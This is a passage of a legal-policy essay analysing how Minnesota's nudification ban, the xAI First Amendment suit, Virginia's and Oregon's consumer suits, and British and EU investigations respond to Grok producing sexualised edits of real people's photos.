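Federal law divides responsibility between the user who publishes an image and the platform that hosts it. A user who breaks the Take It Down Act can go to prison. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate sent to the House in January, would also let victims sue users for damages.

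Neither measure specifies how a developer must build its model. The Take It Down Act also does not cover a picture of an adult that its maker never shares. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes most of Grok's bikini pictures.

### What Minnesota's law forbids

Three women told Minnesota legislators about a man they trusted who had turned their photos into pornography. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and made similar material of more than 80 other women. The legislature passed the ban by 197 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on 7 May.

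The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* applies to anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service. It covers general-purpose editors such as Grok as well as sites built for undressing people. An owner must not let users nudify images with the service or nudify images for them. Advertising such a service is also illegal. The statute defines nudifying as altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part that the original photo of an identifiable person didn't show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe the part belongs to the person in the photo.

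The statute borrows its definition of intimate parts from Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, so the ban extends well beyond nudity. In its brief, the state says the law covers a tool that takes a fully clothed person and shows them in a Speedo. A bikini edit of the holiday photo would very likely count too, and xAI would be responsible even if the stranger never posted it.

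The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees. xAI calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would face $50 billion in penalties, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). That figure assumes the maximum penalty for every image, and a court could impose far less.

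Under the law's text, neither reasonable safeguards nor consent is a defence. The law exempts only tools that require "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" from the user, which protects photo editing by hand. A company might argue that it doesn't "allow" an edit it tried to block. But when xAI complained that the law imposes liability without fault, the state didn't offer that reading and instead answered that xAI's own figures showed how much illegal material Grok was producing.

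This is my main difficulty with treating the law as a simple corrective to xAI's position.

 

A developer that blocks 99% of forbidden edits breaks the law in the same way as one that blocks none, only less often. In OpenAI's own tests of Images 2.5, about one in 200 deliberate attempts produced a forbidden sexual image, which suggests that even a careful developer could face penalties.

### Whether the ban restricts speech

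xAI's suit rests on the First Amendment. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case, lists two theories: that the law restricts speech because of its content, and that it is overbroad, meaning that it forbids too much lawful speech along with the unlawful kind. If a court accepts the first theory, Minnesota must show that the ban is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. xAI concedes that the state has a real interest in stopping non-consensual nude images, so the dispute is mostly about breadth.

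The company's examples include shirtless men, harmless swimwear pictures and a satirical image of two politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. It objects that the law has no exceptions for art, journalism, medicine or politics, or for people who agree to the edit. It also argues that Minnesota could rely on narrower laws, including the Take It Down Act and the state's own deepfake statute.

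Minnesota replies that the law regulates what a tool can do, and that supplying a tool isn't speech. Its lawyers point out that xAI calls Grok a "tool" and describes the output as images "that users create". xAI's argument against Harwood thus helps Minnesota, because the more users control Grok, the harder it is for xAI to claim the pictures as its own expression. The state adds that xAI can't speak for users who want to nudify people, since it bans them and has begun to sue them.

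The state is less persuasive when it says the law has nothing to do with content. Nobody can tell whether an edit breaks the law without looking at what the picture shows. On satire, the state answers that nobody would mistake a parody for fact, but a viewer could recognise the sumo picture as a joke and still find the bodies realistic. On consent, the state says an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That doesn't help a shopper who wants to see herself in a swimsuit before she buys it, and an app that shows her that picture may break the law.

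Minnesota's case for acting against the tool is stronger. Removing a picture or prosecuting its maker can happen only after the picture exists, and depends on finding the picture or identifying the maker. The state cites *MGM v. Grokster*, a 2005 Supreme Court case about file-sharing software, to argue that suing a distributor may be the only practical way to stop mass misuse. But the Court held distributors liable for promoting illegal use, and Minnesota's law requires no such fault.

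The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group, supported an earlier version of the law in February (ACLU of Minnesota, *HF 1606*, 2026) but opposed the final one. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), the group said that the First Amendment protects creating the technology but that non-consensual images can still harm people, and that the final bill "does not strike that balance". Masnick says the legislature ignored guidance from Minnesota's supreme court, which in 2020 upheld a law against sharing intimate images without consent and explained which limits made it constitutional. An exception for consent and a defence for effective safeguards would answer much of this criticism and still put the duty on the developer.

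The US Justice Department entered the case on 18 August, partly on xAI's side, but did not ask the judge to block the law. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. Gizmodo reported that it also warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow the AI industry. The department describes federal law accurately, but a state law can go further than a federal one without conflicting with it.

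### An injunction refused, then granted

On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't later repair. The company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and Frank wrote that this delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" (quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

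xAI appealed the same day. Frank again refused to suspend the law during the appeal, but on 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, granted xAI's request, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported. Courts usually consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such a request, so the order is a mildly good sign for xAI. It is not a ruling that the law is unconstitutional.

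The pause may also be narrower than it appears from the headlines. xAI had asked the trial court to bar enforcement only against xAI. The attorney general is the only defendant, so victims may still be able to bring their own suits under the law.

The ban had already changed Grok in Minnesota by the time Frank paused it, according to Ticong (2026) in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. xAI had told the court that it would have to restrict image editing there, and its witness said that it could switch the feature off selectively. A state can therefore change how a general-purpose tool works within its borders without collecting any penalties, though the restrictions may also have blocked lawful edits.

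### The European Union's ban

The European Union's ban on AI nudification tools, part of its AI Act, began to apply in the first week of December 2026. Its effect on xAI will depend largely on how regulators treat a general-purpose editor whose safeguards sometimes fail. Minnesota's law makes no allowance in that case for a company's efforts to prevent misuse. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, doubts that Europe needed another prohibition when it had yet to enforce its existing rules vigorously. She argues that xAI deliberately removed Grok's safeguards or chose not to build them, in pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. If so, a new ban will change little unless regulators are willing to impose penalties under it. Minnesota's experience gives some reason to expect the ban to have more effect, since xAI altered Grok there when it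 had only been threatened with penalties.

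## Holding a company to its safety promises: the Virginia and Oregon suits and the European investigations

Minnesota and the European Union responded to nudification with new prohibitions. Virginia and Oregon instead sued xAI, X Corp. and SpaceX in November 2026 under ordinary consumer law, over what the companies had told the public about their safeguards. Regulators in Britain and the EU are investigating X under legal duties that predate the flood of images. The AI industry had also made promises about sexual images that were not backed by law.

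### Pledges xAI did not sign

In September 2024 Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse images, as the White House (2024) announced. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages, joined them in promising to source training data responsibly. The five companies also promised to test their models for such images. The wording gave them wide discretion. ABC News' *Tech companies commit to fighting harmful AI sexual imagery* reports that they would remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

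Thorn, a US nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, runs another set of commitments called Safety by Design. Thorn's *Generative AI Principles* lists eleven signatories, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI. The signatories also promise to publish their progress, according to Thorn (2025), which gives outsiders something to check. But signing does not guarantee good conduct, and the Tennessee teenagers are now suing both xAI and Stability AI, one of the signatories.

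xAI is on neither list. It did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, along with fifteen other companies named in THE Journal's *16 Companies Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024). Those commitments ask developers to identify and manage the risks of their most advanced models, and to publish a framework for the severe ones. The framework that xAI published in August 2025 deals mainly with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. A company could follow it to the letter and still release an editor that undresses strangers.

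None of these pledges carries a penalty, and a victim can't sue on one as if it were a contract. But a public pledge is also a statement to customers, and American consumer law forbids businesses to mislead customers about what they sell. A company that signs a pledge and ignores it therefore risks a lawsuit for deception, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against signing. xAI avoided that risk by not signing the pledges on sexual images, but it and X had published rules and assurances of their own.

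### What Virginia and Oregon must prove

On 23 November, Virginia sued in Richmond and Oregon sued in Multnomah County, which includes Portland. The defendants include two companies that formerly used the xAI name and are now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). Baltimore had sued the same corporate group in March under the city's consumer protection ordinance (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026).

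Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about safeguards. Oregon cites X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation and xAI's rules against it (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, accuses the company of "false reassurances" that people's data and images would be safe on X (Virginia Office of the Attorney General, *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*).

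This theory is attractive because it relies on statements the companies made themselves, such as X's zero-tolerance policy. When a victim sues over a picture, by contrast, xAI can argue that the user created it and that Section 230 therefore applies. In the case of the woman with the holiday photo, Virginia would have to show that X had misled people like her about the safeguards on the service where she posted, but not whether the stranger or xAI made the altered picture.

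The Richmond court has already accepted a similar argument. In October 2025 it let Virginia's consumer protection suit against TikTok proceed on every count and held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the claims, according to the Virginia Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Miyares' Suit Against TikTok Moves Forward*. An early trial court ruling doesn't bind the judge in the Grok case, but it gives Virginia a better precedent than the victims have for their claims about generated images.

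The states still have to show that the statements were misleading, which may be harder than it appears from the press releases. "Zero tolerance" could mean that X's software stops every abusive image, or only that X punishes users it catches. A rule against certain uses is different from a claim that the product will prevent them. Courts also tend to forgive vague boasts that no reasonable customer would take literally. X's 14 January announcement about the @Grok account is a better target because it was specific, and a court can compare it with what the account did afterwards.

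The companies may also argue that most people use X for free and so bought nothing. TikTok is free too, and that did not protect it at the same stage of its case. The states have good reason to look beyond Grok's own users. According to company filings that Silverman cites from Oregon's complaint, X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users in the year to March 2026, and about 117 million used Grok's AI features. Roughly four in five didn't use those features, but a stranger could still use Grok to alter their photos.

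Consumer law does not serve some victims well. South Carolina Roe, one of the plaintiffs in California, apparently had no X account, so it is hard to argue that X's assurances deceived her. Virginia is seeking restitution for consumers, but any civil penalties would go to the state.

### Oregon's claim about the product itself

Oregon also claims that the companies failed to disclose serious defects they knew about, and that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an "unconscionable" trade practice. Silverman lists the safeguards the state considers standard in the industry: adversarial testing before release, filters on requests and outputs, independent evaluations, and monitoring of the tricks people use to get past restrictions.

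If a court ordered xAI only to stop misleading Virginians about Grok's safeguards, xAI could comply by promising less instead of improving them. Oregon's unconscionability claim goes further because, if it succeeded, the weak safeguards would be unlawful whatever the companies had said about them. It is also legally riskier. Oregon's statute gives a non-exhaustive list of unconscionable tactics, and most of them involve sellers who exploit a customer's ignorance or weakness, whereas the people Grok harmed were often not the ones using it. The claim also closely resembles the victims' design-defect claims, so xAI will probably raise Section 230 against it.

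xAI and X Corp. together sent the US clearinghouse 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation in December and 220,234 in January. Oregon treats the increase as evidence of weak safeguards, but it could also reflect better detection, and much of it may have nothing to do with Grok. xAI said in July that it had sent 73,604 reports in 2026. If the two counts use the same definition, at least 66% of January's reports came from X Corp., whose reports also cover ordinary uploads.

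The complaint's figures on xAI's reports are more damaging. xAI had sent more than 135,000 since the start of 2025, but fewer than 13,500 gave investigators enough information to act on at first. Investigators can sometimes fill in missing details later, so *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) goes too far in calling the remaining 90% "completely useless". Still, the missing details weaken xAI's claim that its reports prove it polices its users.

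### What 1,000 violations would cost

Blair and Lewis (2026) report in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* that Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. Oregon's law allows up to $25,000. For 1,000 wilful violations, the maximum is $2.5 million in Virginia and $25 million in Oregon. Under Minnesota's ban, penalties for 1,000 images could reach $500 million.

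The maximum penalty in Oregon depends on how the court counts violations. Suppose X published one misleading sentence and 1,000 people in Oregon read it. If the sentence is one violation, the most Oregon can collect for it is $25,000. If each reading is a separate violation, the maximum is $25 million. Oregon asks the court to count every misrepresentation, omission and unconscionable tactic separately, according to Popular AI, but that leaves open how many times to count a sentence that many people saw. A company that has set aside more than half a billion dollars for lawsuits could easily absorb most of these sums.

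Wilfulness is probably the easier point for Oregon to prove, because its statute covers a business that knew or should have known it was breaking the law. Safety staff at X had warned management before the launch, and a press investigation had exposed the problem in May 2025.

Both states want a court order, which could matter more than the money. An earlier letter from a group of attorneys general suggests what it might contain. They asked xAI how it would stop Grok from producing such images, delete existing ones and let X users decide whether Grok may edit their content, according to the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*. Giving users that control would have protected the woman's holiday photo without anyone having to judge whether a bikini is sexual.

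### X's reply

X's safety team said on the day of the suits that people had made these images by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", that the company had acted promptly to tighten its protections, and that the offenders deserved prosecution. Some users certainly did circumvent the safeguards, and xAI has accused Terry Harwood of it in court. But Grok complied so readily in the Reuters tests that it is hard to believe circumvention generally explains the images made in January.

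The reply also helps less against a claim of deception than against a claim over a picture, because a user's bad intentions have no bearing on whether X described its safeguards accurately. The companies have a real defence if the safeguards were good and determined people beat them, but not if a plain request was enough. According to the same statement, classifiers (programs that sort content automatically) "screen every prompt before an image is generated" and check every output afterwards. This assurance is far more precise than "zero tolerance", and a state could test it.

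### Britain's investigation and the gap for standalone chatbots

Britain's Online Safety Act imposes duties on a service whether or not the service has promised anything. X must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and swiftly remove any that X knows about. Ofcom, the regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

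Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open on 14 October. Ofcom had issued no provisional finding, which would set out its evidence and let X respond. During the investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without a completed age check could reach pornography on X in certain circumstances. X fixed the fault at once, and Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case without ruling on it, leaving only the part about illegal content. The fault had little to do with Grok, but X's fix shows that an investigation can lead a company to change its product long before any fine.

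The Act covers Grok only in part. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is covered, the rules on illegal content generally don't apply to a picture it makes for one person without searching the internet.

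Since 6 February, it has been a crime in Britain for the stranger to create or request the altered holiday photo, provided it counts as an intimate image. If he has @Grok make it in a public thread, X must also deal with the result. But as the law stood in February, Ofcom could not investigate xAI for creating the same picture if he made it in the separate Grok app and kept it. Ofcom could consider only whether the app needed age checks for pornography, which would not help the woman in the photo. Data protection law covers some of this gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, opened its own investigation into both X and xAI on 3 February and is examining, among other things, whether Grok had adequate safeguards against harmful images.

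Ofcom also has difficulty acting quickly. It can ask a court to cut off a service's payments or advertising, or to block it, before an investigation ends, but it must show that the provider is probably breaking the law and that the harm is too serious to wait. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in October that in practice this takes about as much evidence as a final order. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, suggested that grounds to suspect a breach should be enough in urgent cases. Ofcom would still have to go to court, so he also raised the idea of letting it order a company to take interim action itself.

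The second idea suits a case like Grok's better. Blocking all of X over one feature would block a lot of lawful speech, and Ofcom has said it would rarely seek such an order. An order to turn off edits of real people's photos for a month would affect users far less. It would still restrict a company before anyone had proved a breach, so Parliament would need to set a short time limit and allow a quick appeal.

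Griffiths also reported that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines under the Act on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million, and that only two of the providers had paid, a combined £135,000. Most of the fined companies are small and based abroad. Ofcom expects large firms to be more likely to pay and to have British assets it can seize, so this record is weak evidence of whether X would pay.

### What X's reports to the European Commission left out

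The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to document their risks every year and reduce them. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, examined the three annual reports X has produced and found that none mentioned Grok.

Vergnolle studied how Grok's three variants connect to X and concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. She rejects the argument X could make that Grok is a separate product from another company. Her conclusion seems clearly right for the @Grok account, which posted its pictures in X threads, but is more debatable for the standalone app, whose output may never reach X.

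The reports were also weak on what they did cover. They treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling their access to the platform. One called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" and then classed its spread on X as a "low risk item". A duty to assess risk achieves little if the company can choose what to assess and grade itself, and nobody else checks the work.

The European Commission opened its investigation into Grok on 26 January, and Vergnolle still described the outcome as undecided on 3 December. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It had already fined X €120 million under the same law in December 2025, over issues such as paid verification badges, but that case took almost two years. It can also order urgent interim measures, a power similar to the one Griffiths wants for Ofcom.

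Vergnolle prefers enforcing these rules to writing new ones, partly because she expects that if the Commission can't secure consequences in a case about CSAM, where illegality is "least in doubt", it will do worse on contested matters such as disinformation. Her argument is good, but she overstates how clear the case is by treating all of the estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children as CSAM.

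Her position is strongest for Grok inside X. The existing law covers it, X left it out of its reports, and another prohibition wouldn't have improved those reports. Her position is weaker for tools that aren't part of a very large platform. A small nudification site doesn't have to file the yearly risk reports, and Britain's experience with the Grok app shows that a regulator can't enforce a duty the law never imposed. A ban on the tool is also simpler to apply, because one forbidden picture may be enough to show a breach. Under the existing law, the Commission has to judge whether a company's whole system for managing risk was reasonable. So the EU probably needed its new ban for standalone tools, but for X it mainly needs the Commission to finish the case.

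### Ten months of proceedings and two weeks of product changes

X introduced its main restrictions on 14 January, about three weeks after it added the edit button and two days after Ofcom opened its case. No court or regulator in these proceedings had ordered X to do anything by then. X was facing bad press, two national blocks and the first official inquiries, and nobody outside the company can say which of these influenced it most. Nine months after the restrictions, Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding. The Commission's case had run for more than ten months by early December, and Virginia and Oregon filed their suits more than ten months after the restrictions.

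The evidence is mixed on whether the fast changes worked and lasted. Revealing images from the @Grok account fell steeply by mid-January, but journalists who tested Grok later still got sexualised pictures of real people, and in June the companies failed to convince Canada's Privacy Commissioner that their newer safeguards worked. In the most recent test, Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued, according to Popular AI.

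The inconsistent results are an improvement on January, when Grok complied most of the time, but they don't give a failure rate. Outsiders can try only a few dozen requests, while xAI can count every request its filters refused and sample the ones they let through. Ofcom has used legal powers to demand information from X, and the American states can ask for internal records if their suits proceed. These slow proceedings may therefore be the first to establish how often the January fixes fail.
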